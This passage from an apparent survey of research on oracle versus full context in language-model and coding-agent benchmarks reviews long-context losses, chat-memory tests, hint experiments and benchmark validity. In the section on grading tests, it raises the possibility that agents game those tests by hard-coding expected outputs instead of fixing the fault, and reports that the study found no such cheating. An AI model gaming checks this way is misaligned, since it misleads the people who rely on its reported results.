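Raju and colleagues also report that successful agent runs were shorter than failed ones. With DeepSeek-R1, successful runs averaged about 8,500 tokens and failed ones 15,600. But harder bugs take more steps, so the long runs may have failed because the bugs were harder rather than because of the length.

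*You don't need long context* (2026) tested the effect of limiting context length on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It made each agent compact its earlier context (replace it with a shorter version) whenever it approached a limit. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol did at least as well as the baseline at every limit tested, and Claude improved at every limit except the tightest, 16,000 tokens, where it lost 1.2 points. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, a limit of 32,000 tokens raised Claude's score by 5.6 points. These agents evidently didn't need a long context. Tidying the record of the work may have contributed as much to the gains as shortening it.

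### Length without distraction

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of length. They put filler between the evidence and the question in short problems. The problems covered school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice exams (MMLU), programming (HumanEval) and adding three numbers from a list of 50. To check whether a model could still find the evidence, they asked it in a separate run to recite the problem word for word.

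With essays as the first filler and 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems exactly, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. This doesn't quite prove that it had found the evidence when it answered, because a model may recite a passage when asked and still fail to use it while solving a problem.

Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank space. Scores still fell, though generally less than with essays. In one example, the problem states that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1, and that x3 is x2 plus 46. After 25,000 blank tokens, the model correctly calculated that x2 was 100, but three steps later it wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and so could not find x3.

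In the strictest version, Du and colleagues masked the filler. A language model computes each token by weighting earlier ones, a process called attention, and masking stops it from giving the filler any weight. The model therefore processes the same evidence and question as in the short version, but with a large gap between their positions. The table shows scores with no filler and with 30,000 masked tokens.

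| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, masked | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| Exam questions | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Neither distraction nor a failure to pick out the evidence from other text can explain these losses. Du and colleagues suggest that the models saw too few training examples with such distances between the evidence and the question. But distance isn't the whole explanation, because accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral when they put the blank space before the evidence, so that the question followed the evidence directly.

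Both of these models are small and old. Larger commercial models lost much less in the blank-space test. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school mathematics, 1.0 on exam questions and nothing on the sums, while Gemini 2.0 *gained* 6.2 points on school mathematics. If the problem comes from training, this is what one would expect from models with more practice on long inputs. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models, up to the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and still found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. (Chroma sells retrieval software, so it has an interest in that result.)

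Du and colleagues also found a partial remedy. The model in effect made its own oracle context by reciting the relevant evidence, then solved the problem in a fresh prompt that contained only the recitation and the question. This raised Mistral's score from 35.5% to 66.7% on school mathematics problems accompanied by about 26,000 tokens of essays. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on a test with real documents. The method depends on an accurate recitation, since the model can't go back to the original text.

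### Position and the size of the gold passage

The best-known work on position, *Lost in the Middle* (2023), found that models use information least well when it is near the middle of a long input. Later results are mixed. In Xia's experiment, Qwen3-14B did best by far when the evidence came at the very end, although truncated inputs might explain that. *Lost in the Haystack* (Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues, 2025) found that models did best when the evidence came first.

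Bianchi and colleagues mainly studied the length of the gold passage. They asked seven models the same questions with small, medium and large gold passages, each containing the smaller ones. They placed each passage among roughly 20,000 tokens of distractors on related topics. For a question about the location of a genetic variant, the small passage is one sentence with the answer. The medium passage adds a database query, and the large one also includes the rows the query returned. The table shows Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on the biomedical questions, in percent.

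| Gold passage | Alone | Among distractors (average) | At the start | Near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 96 | 48 | 94 | 33 |
| Large | 96 | 73 | 84 | 65 |

The size of the gold passage made no difference when it was the only context. Among distractors, the smaller passage was easier to miss, with an oracle gap of 48 points compared with 23 for the large one. Two benchmarks with the same questions, distractors and oracle scores could therefore have very different gaps because one annotator marked a sentence and the other a longer extract.

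GPT-4o's score rose from 77% with the small passage to 98% with the large one, and Llama 3.1 405B's rose from 74% to 92%. Bianchi and colleagues think that larger passages attract more of the model's attention because they contain more relevant words. Repetition could be just as important, because the database rows give the same location as the answer sentence, so the large passage contains the answer two or three times. Bianchi and colleagues also acknowledge a possible confounder, which is that longer passages make up a larger share of the input. In a further test on mathematics problems, models still did worse with small passages than with large ones when the distractors grew from about 25,000 to 75,000 tokens.

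### Distractors that resemble the evidence

The content of the surrounding text matters too. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026) tests agents that answer questions about digital models of buildings and must remember facts users mentioned in earlier sessions. When the agent received only the users' earlier messages, which contained all those facts, it answered 83.2% of the questions correctly. Adding the assistant's earlier answers reduced this to 44.1%.

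The facts were still in the prompt, but accuracy on the remembered facts alone fell from 95.1% to 74.1%. The longer prompt may account for some of the loss, but a fall of 39 points is far more than GPT-4o lost with 30,000 tokens of blank space. Old answers to similar questions are particularly distracting because they are about the same buildings and look like what the agent has to produce. A model could easily repeat one instead of working out a new answer.

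Estimating the effect of full context from unrelated filler is therefore risky. A folder of 398 recipes would probably reduce accuracy on the dishwasher question less than 20 leaflets about other appliances would.

### Long chat histories

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LongMemEval*, compared oracle and full context for an assistant's memory of past conversations. Each of their 500 questions concerns facts that a user revealed in one or more chat sessions, often in passing. For example, a user asking for help with car insurance might mention having just bought the car. Wu and colleagues placed these evidence sessions among unrelated ones to make a history of about 115,000 tokens. According to *MoM* (2026), a paper on memory systems, a history contains 47.7 sessions on average, and the oracle version keeps 1.9 of them.

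GPT-4o answered 87.0% of the questions correctly with the evidence sessions and 60.6% with the full history. Llama 3.1 70B's score fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Wu and colleagues also tried a prompt that made the models take notes on the relevant facts before answering. This raised Llama 70B's score by 10.4 points, to 84.8%, with the evidence sessions, but lowered it by 4.8 points, to 28.6%, with the full history. A developer who chose the prompt by testing only with the evidence sessions would therefore have reduced accuracy in a system that uses the full history.

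*Chain-of-Memory* repeats the comparison with a stricter oracle context. It gives the models only the annotated evidence, about 300 tokens per question, instead of whole sessions. It also reports the percentage of correct answers for each type of question.

| Type of question | GPT-4o-mini, evidence | GPT-4o-mini, full | Qwen3-32B, evidence | Qwen3-32B, full | Gemini 2.5 Pro, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
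| Facts from one session | 83.3 | 68.6 | 89.7 | 73.7 | 90.4 |
| Facts from several sessions | 82.7 | 39.9 | 81.2 | 41.4 | 86.5 |
| Dates and order of events | 69.2 | 44.4 | 70.7 | 38.4 | 91.0 |
| Facts that changed over time | 88.5 | 76.9 | 85.9 | 70.5 | 88.5 |
| All | 80.2 | 55.8 | 81.8 | 55.2 | 89.2 |

For the two smaller models, the gap is about 15 points when the facts come from one session and 40 or more when they come from several. Given only the evidence, these models did nearly as well on questions about several sessions as on the others, so combining the facts wasn't especially hard, and the difficulty was in collecting them from a long history.

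The paper has no evidence-only run for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the model's oracle gap is unknown. The gap can be at most 10.8 points, because the model scored 89.2% with the full history. That maximum is less than half the gap of either smaller model.

LongMemEval's histories may be easier than real ones. Wu and colleagues took the unrelated sessions from public chat collections and from simulated users whose details did not conflict with the evidence. A real person's history would contain more sessions that are easy to confuse with the evidence, such as earlier conversations about cars the user considered but never bought.

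### Late-2026 models

Frontier models have become much better at finding things in very long inputs. A common test is MRCR v2, in which a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the third. The table lists scores in rough order of release. Scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*, those for Gemini 3 Pro from Research & Development World, those for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 from allthings.how, those for GPT-5.4 from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), and those for the last two models from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

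| Model | Shorter input | Up to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not reported | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% at 128,000 | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% at 256,000 | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | not reported | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% at 256,000 | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% at 256,000–512,000 | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% at 256,000–512,000 | 96.3% |

The OpenAI models' scores in the last column cover inputs of 512,000 tokens or more, so they are slightly easier to achieve than scores at a full million. Even so, the best score rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in less than a year. Willison (2026) commented in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting problems with long inputs.

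Newer models don't always do better with long contexts. Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much as its predecessor at a million tokens, although the same comparison on allthings.how lists a higher SWE-bench Verified score for it, 87.6% against 80.8%. MRCR tests whether a model can find and copy a passage, but Du and colleagues found that models could copy a problem perfectly and still fail to solve it. A perfect MRCR score therefore doesn't mean that the oracle gap has closed.

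Direct comparisons suggest that the gap between full-context and oracle-context scores has narrowed for the strongest models, at least on documents of ordinary length. In Sourati and colleagues' tests on PDFs, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.4 points lower with all the pages than with the oracle pages. The difference was only 4.8 points for GPT-6 Astra and 2.6 for Claude Opus 5.5, though these models read the longer documents in batches. Andreev found no visible loss for Grok 4.3 with 70,000 tokens of group chat.

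There is less evidence on harder tasks and much longer inputs. The 6- and 8-point gaps on VeriSoftBench come from models released in late 2025. *LongSocialBench* (2026), which tests models on long online discussions, reports average scores of 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 58.3% for GPT-5 with the full thread. Without scores for the relevant posts alone, these results don't show whether the errors came from the length of the threads or the difficulty of the questions.

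Selecting the relevant context would save money even for a model with no oracle gap, because long inputs cost more. At GPT-6 Astra's standard price of $10 per million input tokens, reading a full LongMemEval history costs about $1.15 per question, while reading only the evidence sessions would cost about $0.05. Reusing a stored copy of the history can reduce the difference when a user asks several questions in a row.

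## What does oracle information add when a coding agent can search for itself?

A coding agent starts with the text of an issue and the whole repository. It can search, open files, run the program, read the error message and try again. If it also receives the files that the fix changes, it gets only files it could have opened itself. The oracle information is then a hint that may save some searching and a few mistakes.

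The value of a hint $h$ is the difference it makes to the same agent on the same tasks:

$$\Delta_h=S_{\text{agent}+h}-S_{\text{agent}}$$

The gain from oracle information is still an oracle gap, but its size depends heavily on the agent. Naming the file to edit helps very little if the agent would have found it on its second search. The recovered fraction no longer applies directly, because it needs a no-context baseline, and there isn't an obvious one for an agent that can open the whole repository.

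Comparing an unaided agent with a model that gets the oracle files in a single prompt, as in SWE-bench's original oracle setting, doesn't isolate what the oracle information adds. Only the agent gets feedback on its patch, as in the bug-fixing study by Raju and colleagues, and this may be why it does better. A cleaner experiment would compare the same agent with and without the oracle information.

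### Five kinds of hint

Suppose a hotel's booking program charges for an extra night whenever a stay runs past the end of a month. A colleague who knew the fix could give a coding agent several kinds of hints. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *ORACLE-SWE*, choosing the ones that earlier work on coding agents discusses most. They call these hints "signals" and extract them automatically from each benchmark's reference fixes and tests.

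| Signal | What the agent receives | In the hotel example |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction test | The tests that fail before the fix and pass after it, with their code and the command to run them | A test that bills a stay from 30 January to 2 February and expects three nights |
| Regression test | The names of tests that pass already and must keep passing, with the command | Tests of stays within one month |
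| Edit location | The files, functions and lines that the reference fix changed | Lines 40–46 of `stays.py`, in `count_nights` |
| Execution context | The chain of function calls that leads to the fault, with the code around each call | `make_invoice` calls `price_stay`, which calls `count_nights` |
| API usage | The function calls that the fix adds or changes, with their arguments and definitions | `days_between(arrival, departure)` |

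To get the execution context, Li and colleagues run the reproduction tests on the faulty program and save the stack trace, the list of calls that were active when the error occurred. They hide the entries that come from the tests. This often leaves nothing, because the program returns a wrong value without crashing and only the test detects the error. In those cases they record the calls that lead to the lines changed by the reference fix, so the execution context also reveals the edit location.

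The agent was SWE-agent, limited to 120 steps per task. Li and colleagues presented each signal in the agent's first prompt as a colleague's work and told the agent to trust it. Some prompts also restricted how the agent could use the signal. Given the edit location, it had to change every listed place and nothing else, and given the API usage, it had to use all the listed calls with exactly the same arguments.

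The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified (459), SWE-bench-Live (353) and SWE-bench Pro (431, of which 220 are in Python and 211 in Go). The two newer benchmarks matter most today, because the best agents resolve nearly all of SWE-bench Verified without hints. Li and colleagues used older models. They ran GPT-5 and GPT-4o on Verified, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the other two.

The table gives their results by type of task, as percentages of tasks resolved. Refactoring means reorganizing code without changing what it does.

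| Hint | Bug fixes | New features | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 13.3 | 28.4 |
| Regression test | 29.2 | 15.6 | 29.9 |
| Edit location | 37.1 | 21.6 | 39.0 |
| API usage | 37.7 | 21.2 | 50.0 |
| Execution context | 39.8 | 22.6 | 40.9 |
| Reproduction test | 67.3 | 59.5 | 70.4 |

The reproduction test adds more than 40 points for every type of task, and the regression test adds the least. Li and colleagues describe the order of all five hints as consistent, but the middle three are too close to rank on bug fixes and new features. In refactoring, API usage clearly adds more than the other two. That makes sense if many of these tasks consist of switching to an existing function, since the hint names it. On SWE-bench-Live, the hints made nearly the same difference, within 2%, to Claude Code, a more elaborate agent.

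The hints also changed how the agent worked. The edit location mostly reduced reading. With it, the agent opened an average of 4.0 files instead of 8.0, but made slightly more edits (9.3 instead of 8.8). The reproduction test reduced trial and error as well as reading. With it, the agent made only 6.2 edits and ran tests 4.7 times instead of 11.5.

### Combinations of hints

With all five signals, the agent resolved at least 97% of the tasks in each of the four model-benchmark combinations that Li and colleagues tried. They take this as evidence that their list is complete. It also suggests that the five signals together nearly determine the patch, since the agent knows which lines to change, which functions to call with which arguments, and which tests the result must pass. Even GPT-4o, a far weaker model than GPT-5, reached 97%, so there can't have been much left to work out.

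Pairs of signals are more informative. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Pro's Python tasks that GPT-5 resolved with each pair.

| | Reproduction test | API usage | Execution context | Edit location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression test | 56.8 | 38.2 | 31.8 | 29.1 |
| Edit location | 80.0 | 48.2 | 34.1 | |
| Execution context | 79.1 | 44.1 | | |
| API usage | 60.0 | | | |

Adding the edit location to the execution context raised the result only from 31.7% to 34.1%, because the two largely overlap. For 170 of these 220 tasks, the execution context came from the recorder placed at the edit location.

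Together, the edit location and the reproduction test give 80.0%. The agent knows where to work and what the result should be. In the hotel example, an agent that knows only the location may change `count_nights` in a way that looks reasonable but is wrong for some stays. If it also has the test, it sees the failure and can correct the same few lines.

The usefulness of a hint therefore depends on what else the agent has. API usage is the best of the three code hints and the edit location is the worst when the agent also has the regression test. With the reproduction test, the order reverses, and the edit location leads API usage by 20 points. This reversal isn't general. With GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, adding API usage to the reproduction test gave the best result, 68.0%, compared with 64.9% for adding the edit location.

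### Tests that are also the grading tests

One objection to the result for reproduction tests is that the same tests are used to judge the patch, so the agent can see part of the grading criteria and keep revising until it passes. It could even write code that recognizes the test's inputs and returns the expected outputs without fixing the fault.

Li and colleagues looked for that kind of cheating by inspecting 50 patches by hand and having GPT-5 check the rest, and they found none. This is good evidence that the agents solved the problems they were set. But even without cheating, the agents could still have learned something from the tests that a real user would not have known, such as the exact wording of an error message that the issue never mentions.

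Li and colleagues also replaced the test code with plain-language requirements, which a model had summarized from the tests without including any code or assertions (the lines that compare results with expected values). The benefit fell by only 4%. The agent no longer had the grading tests, so the chance to rerun them can't be the main cause of the benefit. Li and colleagues conclude that the tests help because they clarify what the issue asks for. They are probably right, but the summary still came from the hidden tests, so a good summary will mention anything a test demands that the issue leaves open.

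A second experiment avoids the hidden tests. A stronger model spent up to 50 steps finding one of the signals by itself, and a weaker model then had 70 steps to solve the task using what the stronger model had found. The table shows how many percentage points this added to the weaker model's success rate on samples of 100 tasks from each dataset.

| Tasks | Finder and solver | Regression test | Edit location | API usage | Execution context | Reproduction test |
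|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | GPT-5, GPT-4o | 4 | 12 | 8 | 14 | 26 |
| Live | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 14 | 24 |
| Pro, Python | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 9 | 28 |
| Pro, Go | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 10 | 19 |

Reproduction tests again help the most, this time written without access to the grading tests. Only 20.5% of them fully reproduced the issue, and 55.5% missed some cases. The rest either failed to show the fault or came from an agent that could not figure out how to run the program. If incomplete tests help this much, leaked grading criteria can't fully explain the oracle result.

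However, much of the gain comes from the stronger model. When the weaker model did both jobs, its success rate rose by at most 4%. But with reproduction tests, the pair did better than the stronger model alone, so writing the test first seems to have some value beyond letting the stronger model pass on its own solution in the form of a test.

Finding the hint also costs money, which an oracle experiment doesn't count. On SWE-bench Pro's Python tasks, writing the reproduction test cost an average of $0.94, and solving the task with it cost $0.47. GPT-5 working alone on the full set cost $0.85 per task.

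### Agents that beat an oracle prompt

Making code faster is a harder test of the oracle setting, because a program could usually save time in many places. *SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 140 tasks from nine popular Python projects, each based on a developer's change that made the code measurably faster.

In the oracle setting, the model gets the functions that the expert changed and the complete files containing them, and writes a patch in one pass. In the realistic setting, it gets the whole repository and the names of the functions that the speed tests call directly. These functions average 30.1 per task, compared with 7.6 in the oracle setting, and are often not the ones that need changing.

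To measure the gain, He and colleagues run each test 20 times on the old code and 20 times on the new. They then reduce the old running times by 1%, 2%, 3% and so on, until a statistical test no longer finds the new code faster. The gain is the largest reduction at which the new code still tests as faster, so a patch gets credit only for a speedup that clearly exceeds the noise. A patch that breaks the program is given a gain of zero.

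| Method | Correct patches | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, oracle files | 61.43% | 1.24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Agentless | 70.71% | 0.41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenHands | 77.86% | 2.26% |
| Human experts | 100% | 10.85% |

Agentless takes the model through a fixed sequence of steps to find the code, write candidate patches, and choose one by running tests. OpenHands is an agent that decides what to do next. With the same model, Agentless scored 0.83 points below the oracle prompt, while OpenHands scored 1.02 points above it. None of the ten models tested with the oracle files matched OpenHands. The best, Claude Sonnet 4, gained 1.76%.

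A negative gap doesn't mean that searching is better than knowing where to look, because the two setups also differ in other ways. OpenHands could revise its work and change any part of the program, while the oracle prompt pointed the model to the places that one expert had chosen. About half of OpenHands' lead comes from producing more correct patches. Among correct patches alone, the average gain was about 2.9% with OpenHands and 2.0% with the oracle files. The lead is also small in absolute terms. Two tasks with a 70% speedup would add one percentage point to the average over 140 tasks.

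*SWE-Opt* repeats the comparison with models newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 102 tasks from three data-analysis libraries. It tests three models from a single prompt, with either oracle files or files found by BM25, and as agents with up to 50 steps. The agents could run code but didn't see the benchmark's speed tests. "Measurable change" in the table is the share of all tasks in which a correct patch changed the running time by clearly more than the noise.

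| Model | Correct, oracle | Correct, BM25 | Correct, agent | Measurable change, oracle | Measurable change, BM25 | Measurable change, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.4% | 68.6% | 85.3% | 3.9% | 0% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | 55.9% | 84.3% | 2.0% | 12.7% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 50.0% | 57.8% | 94.1% | 12.7% | 13.7% | 17.6% |

All three agents beat the oracle prompt on both measures. Gemini rose from 50.0% to 94.1% correct, probably because an agent can run its patch and fix what it breaks. In the oracle condition, Gemini already had the right files and 93.1% of its patches applied, so neither file search nor patch format explains the rise.

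*SWE-Opt* concludes that working as an agent makes patches more correct without making the code faster, which fits Gemini but is too strong for GPT-5.2 and Claude. With the oracle files, GPT-5.2 made 4 measurable changes to running time and Claude made 2. As agents, they made 15 each. A measurable change can be a slowdown, and GPT-5.2's 4 changes with the oracle files made the code slower on average, whereas its 15 as an agent made it 1.18 times as fast. All three models were still far below the human developers, who measurably changed the running time in 93.1% of tasks.

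With a single prompt, Claude unexpectedly produced 13 measurable changes with BM25 files but only 2 with the oracle files, even though fewer of its BM25 patches were correct. The difference is significant under McNemar's test however the two sets of tasks overlap, but one such result is less surprising when the single-prompt comparison includes six models. Perhaps the files that the expert edited aren't always the best ones for seeing where a program wastes time.

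Neither benchmark gave the oracle files to an agent, so we can't tell how much the agents lost by having to search. We can tell only that revising and testing made up for whatever they lost.

### Where agents look

Another approach is to compare what agents read with what they needed to read. This requires more gold evidence than the list of edited files, because that list omits code that a programmer had to read but not edit. Three benchmarks from 2026 provide this additional evidence in different ways.

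*SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes its gold lines from the records of agents that solved the issue, and limits how many lines a system may select. Qin and Xie (2026), in *Agent Retrieval Bench*, mention its finding that better exploration goes along with better repairs. This could be because exploration helps, or because some issues are easier both to explore and to fix. Gold lines from successful runs also favor agents that search the way those agents did.

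*ContextBench* (2026) had experts mark the code needed for 1,136 difficult issues. It scores four models and five coding agents on how much of the marked code they retrieve and how much of what they retrieve is marked. To check the annotations, it used an oracle-context test, giving a model such as GPT-5 only the marked code and seeing whether it could write a patch that passed the tests. If the model succeeded, the context was very probably sufficient, unless the model remembered the fix from training. *ContextBench* also accepted a context when different annotators largely agreed on it, which is weaker evidence because they can all leave out the same code.

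Qin and Xie define the gold files as those an agent should read next, and build their tasks from several points in a programmer's work. One type of task is to find the file with the underlying fault, given a failed test. Another is to find which other files matter, given a reviewer's comment. In a case from the testing library Hypothesis, the comment was about a test file, but the necessary code was in `core.py` and one other part of the program. A search based on the structure of the code ranked the test file first, although the agent already had it, and left both of the needed files out of its top 20.

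They recorded three agents on 287 of these tasks. An agent using GPT-5.4-mini opened 3.2 files per task on average and never reached a gold file in 35.2% of tasks. Codex, OpenAI's command-line agent, looked at about six files per task and never reached a gold file in 27.2% of tasks with GPT-5.4 and 29.3% with GPT-5.5.

Some of these misses are probably harmless. The gold files come from what developers did at the time, and Qin and Xie acknowledge that other useful files may be unlabeled. They didn't ask the agents to fix anything, so we don't know how many misses would have led to a bad patch. An agent that reaches the right file must still find the relevant lines. The typical gold file has 515 lines, and in the tasks with marked lines, the evidence typically takes up only 27.

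An ordinary search can find some of the files that agents miss. In 16.7% of tasks, a dense retriever had a gold file among its top 20 while Codex with GPT-5.4 never opened one. The reverse happened in 10.1%, and both missed in 10.5%. The comparison favors the retriever, which could list 20 files while Codex looked at about six, but it suggests that an agent would do better if it started from search results.

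Qin and Xie tested this on 45 tasks with Codex and GPT-5.5. They varied which files were in the agent's starting prompt, then let it make up to 16 tool calls before submitting a final set of three files. The F1 score combines recall, the share of gold files that the agent submitted, with precision, the share of submitted files that were gold.

| Files in the first prompt | F1 of final set | Reached a gold file | Tool calls |
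|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 51% | 3.7 |
| Random files, none of them gold | 0.34 | 73% | 8.5 |
| Keyword search | 0.40 | 80% | 6.2 |
| Gold files | 0.63 | 100% | 4.2 |

With random files, the agent reached a gold file in 73% of tasks, up from 51%. The files contained nothing useful, but the agent made more than twice as many tool calls when it had them. A hint can therefore help just by prompting more searching, so a study that compares an oracle hint with no hint may overestimate how much the hint's content helps. Li and colleagues made that comparison in their main experiment. Their run with the weaker model in both roles is a partial check, since lower-quality hints added at most 4%.

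The score of 0.63 with the gold files looks low given that the agent had the answer in its prompt. This is partly because F1 penalizes extra files. Many tasks have only one gold file, and an agent that submits it with two others scores 0.5. Still, in 8 of the 45 tasks, the agent's final set of files scored lower with the gold files provided than without them. With one run per condition, some of those differences may be due to chance.

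An agent's search can also benefit from what the model remembers from training. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tested agents on SWE-bench Verified after changing how each repository looks without changing what the program does. Success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and the agents took more steps. More than 80% of the extra steps went into exploring the repository and finding the place to edit. On familiar projects, then, an unaided agent already has something like a location hint from its training. An oracle hint would probably add more on a company's private code.

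### Issues with no relevant file

Using an oracle context means assuming that the answer is somewhere in the repository. *BeyondSWE* (2026) points out that most of the benchmarks that followed SWE-bench keep this assumption. It is often false for real issues. For example, if a hotel's program shows the wrong exchange rate because the bank's server is sending old data, no file in the repository needs to change, and the best an agent can do is report that.

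The oracle setting can't fairly represent an issue whose cause lies outside the repository, because the correct context would be empty, which would reveal the answer. Qin and Xie include 50 real issues of this kind, which the projects' maintainers had traced to another library, an outside service or a user's mistake. They also include 32 artificial ones that pair an issue with the wrong repository.

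They tested whether a search tool can recognize these issues by returning nothing when its best match scores below a threshold. On a test with both artificial and real issues, this raised a keyword search's overall success from 46.1% to 49.6%, but the gain came from the artificial ones. The search returned nothing for all 32 artificial issues but for only 34% of the real ones, which use the project's own vocabulary and match many of its files.

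With the artificial cases removed, the threshold made all three search methods worse. The keyword search fell from 49.9% to 29.4% because it rejected most of the issues that did have a relevant file. Qin and Xie did not test agents on these issues. An agent could do better than the search tools by running the program and seeing that the fault lies outside it.

### What remains after localization

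In experiments by Li and colleagues, coding agents that were given the edit location still failed on 63% of bug fixes and 78% of new features. This suggests that finding the right place to edit is not their main difficulty.

The hint itself may have caused some of the failures, because the instruction to edit only the listed places ruled out other valid fixes. Agents that located the code themselves often chose other places. In the two-stage experiment, they found 74.9% of the files in the reference fix but only 48.2% of the lines.

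The large effect of the reproduction test suggests that in many of the remaining cases the agent knew where to work but not exactly what the result should be. The agent may have failed to work this out, or the issue may not have specified it. For example, an issue might not say whether a booking program should show an error or charge for zero nights when a guest enters a departure date before the arrival date. An agent can't deduce the answer from the code, yet a hidden test may accept only one of the two. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that issues in these benchmarks are often vague and their tests too strict.

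Agents' own tests also raised success rates, so the agents could work out at least some of the requirements themselves. To separate failures to understand the requirements from failures to implement them, an evaluator could give the agent the edit location and a complete plain-language description of the required behavior. Most remaining failures would then be failures to write the code.

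## What does skipping the search cost in validity?

Suppose a letting agency tests a model that answers tenants' questions. It gives the model each question together with the pages needed to answer it, and the model is right 90% of the time. This result is much better evidence that the model can reason over leases and house rules than that it can do the job of the clerk who answers these questions now.

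Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. External validity is the degree to which its results carry over to other settings, such as everyday use. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes construct validity as how well a score supports a particular claim, so the same score can support some claims better than others. The paper also uses the narrower term content validity for how fully the tasks cover the important parts of the ability.

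An oracle context is a sound way to test the claim that the model can reason over this evidence, because a failed search can't lower the score. The test's makers still have to check that the context is sufficient, that it doesn't leak the answer, and that the model couldn't have answered without it. The test has poor content validity for the claim that the system can do this job, because it leaves out much of the job. The 90% might still predict success in the job if models that read well also search well, but the trial can't show whether they do.

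Few benchmark makers test this. Bean and 28 other experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, and 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity. The first figure may be too high. Bean and colleagues' example of a complete real-world task is writing an SQL query from a question and a database description, but the people who wrote such queries for BIRD often needed outside knowledge about the data, which an analyst in a company would have to look up.

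### The rest of the clerk's job

Suppose a tenant asks whether she may keep a dog. The oracle context contains her lease, which allows pets if the building's rules do, and the building's current rules, which allow one dog per flat. The model combines the two and answers yes.

The clerk starts with only the question. He reads the lease and has to notice that it doesn't settle the matter. Then he has to search for the house rules, perhaps under "animals" because they never use the word "pets", and discard the rules for the agency's other buildings. If he finds one version that forbids dogs and another that allows them, he has to work out which applies. He also has to decide when to stop looking. If the agency has no rules on file for that building, he should tell the tenant that he can't answer yet.

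With an oracle context, the model needs none of these abilities. The selection also helps the model by implying that an answer exists and that every page matters.

Agent studies provide some evidence on how models notice gaps, form queries and decide when to stop searching. In the simulated company, for example, GPT-4o tended to rely on the first result it got. Two benchmarks from 2025 test the other three abilities: judging relevance, handling conflicts and declining to answer. Both give the model a fixed set of texts, so it does no searching.

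### Irrelevant passages and missing answers

Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *GaRAGe*, gave 11 models 2,366 questions, each with about 15 passages from a search of the web or of private collections such as company emails. Professional annotators labelled every passage and found 27% irrelevant and 8% outdated. For 427 questions, they decided that the passages did not support a good answer, so the model should decline. (For some questions, Sorodoc and colleagues picked search results at random to make the task harder, so a good search would probably return fewer bad passages.)

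The models often used passages that they should have ignored. The supplied passages supported every factual sentence in 81.1% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's answers, but the relevant passages alone did so in only 67.8%. So in about 13% of its answers, at least one factual sentence was supported only by a passage that the annotators had not marked as relevant, and that an oracle context would have left out.

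Declining to answer was even harder for the models. The table gives percentages for five of them. An answer counts as adequate if GPT-4o, acting as the judge, compared it with a human-written answer and found no major problem.

| Model | Adequate answers | Declined when it should | Declined when it should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 31.1 | 2.3 |
| Nova Micro | 91.0 | 7.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 90.5 | 21.5 | 1.2 |
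| Mistral | 85.3 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 84.9 | 27.2 | 2.3 |

GPT-4o had the best rate of all 11 models but declined only about 133 of the 427 questions. Nova Micro, Amazon's small model, came second for adequate answers but declined only about 30. GPT-4o's adequacy score may be too high because it judged its own answers, but that doesn't affect the comparison between the other models.

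### Contexts without an answer, or with two

For *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) took questions from ten datasets, including SQuAD and HotpotQA, with passages that contain the answers and so are close to oracle contexts. For about 2,400 questions, they had a language model rewrite the passage to remove the evidence but keep related details. One question is whether more commuters in Dallas carpooled or used public transport in 2009, but the passage gives these figures only for 2015. They told the models being tested to reply "unknown" if the context did not contain the information.

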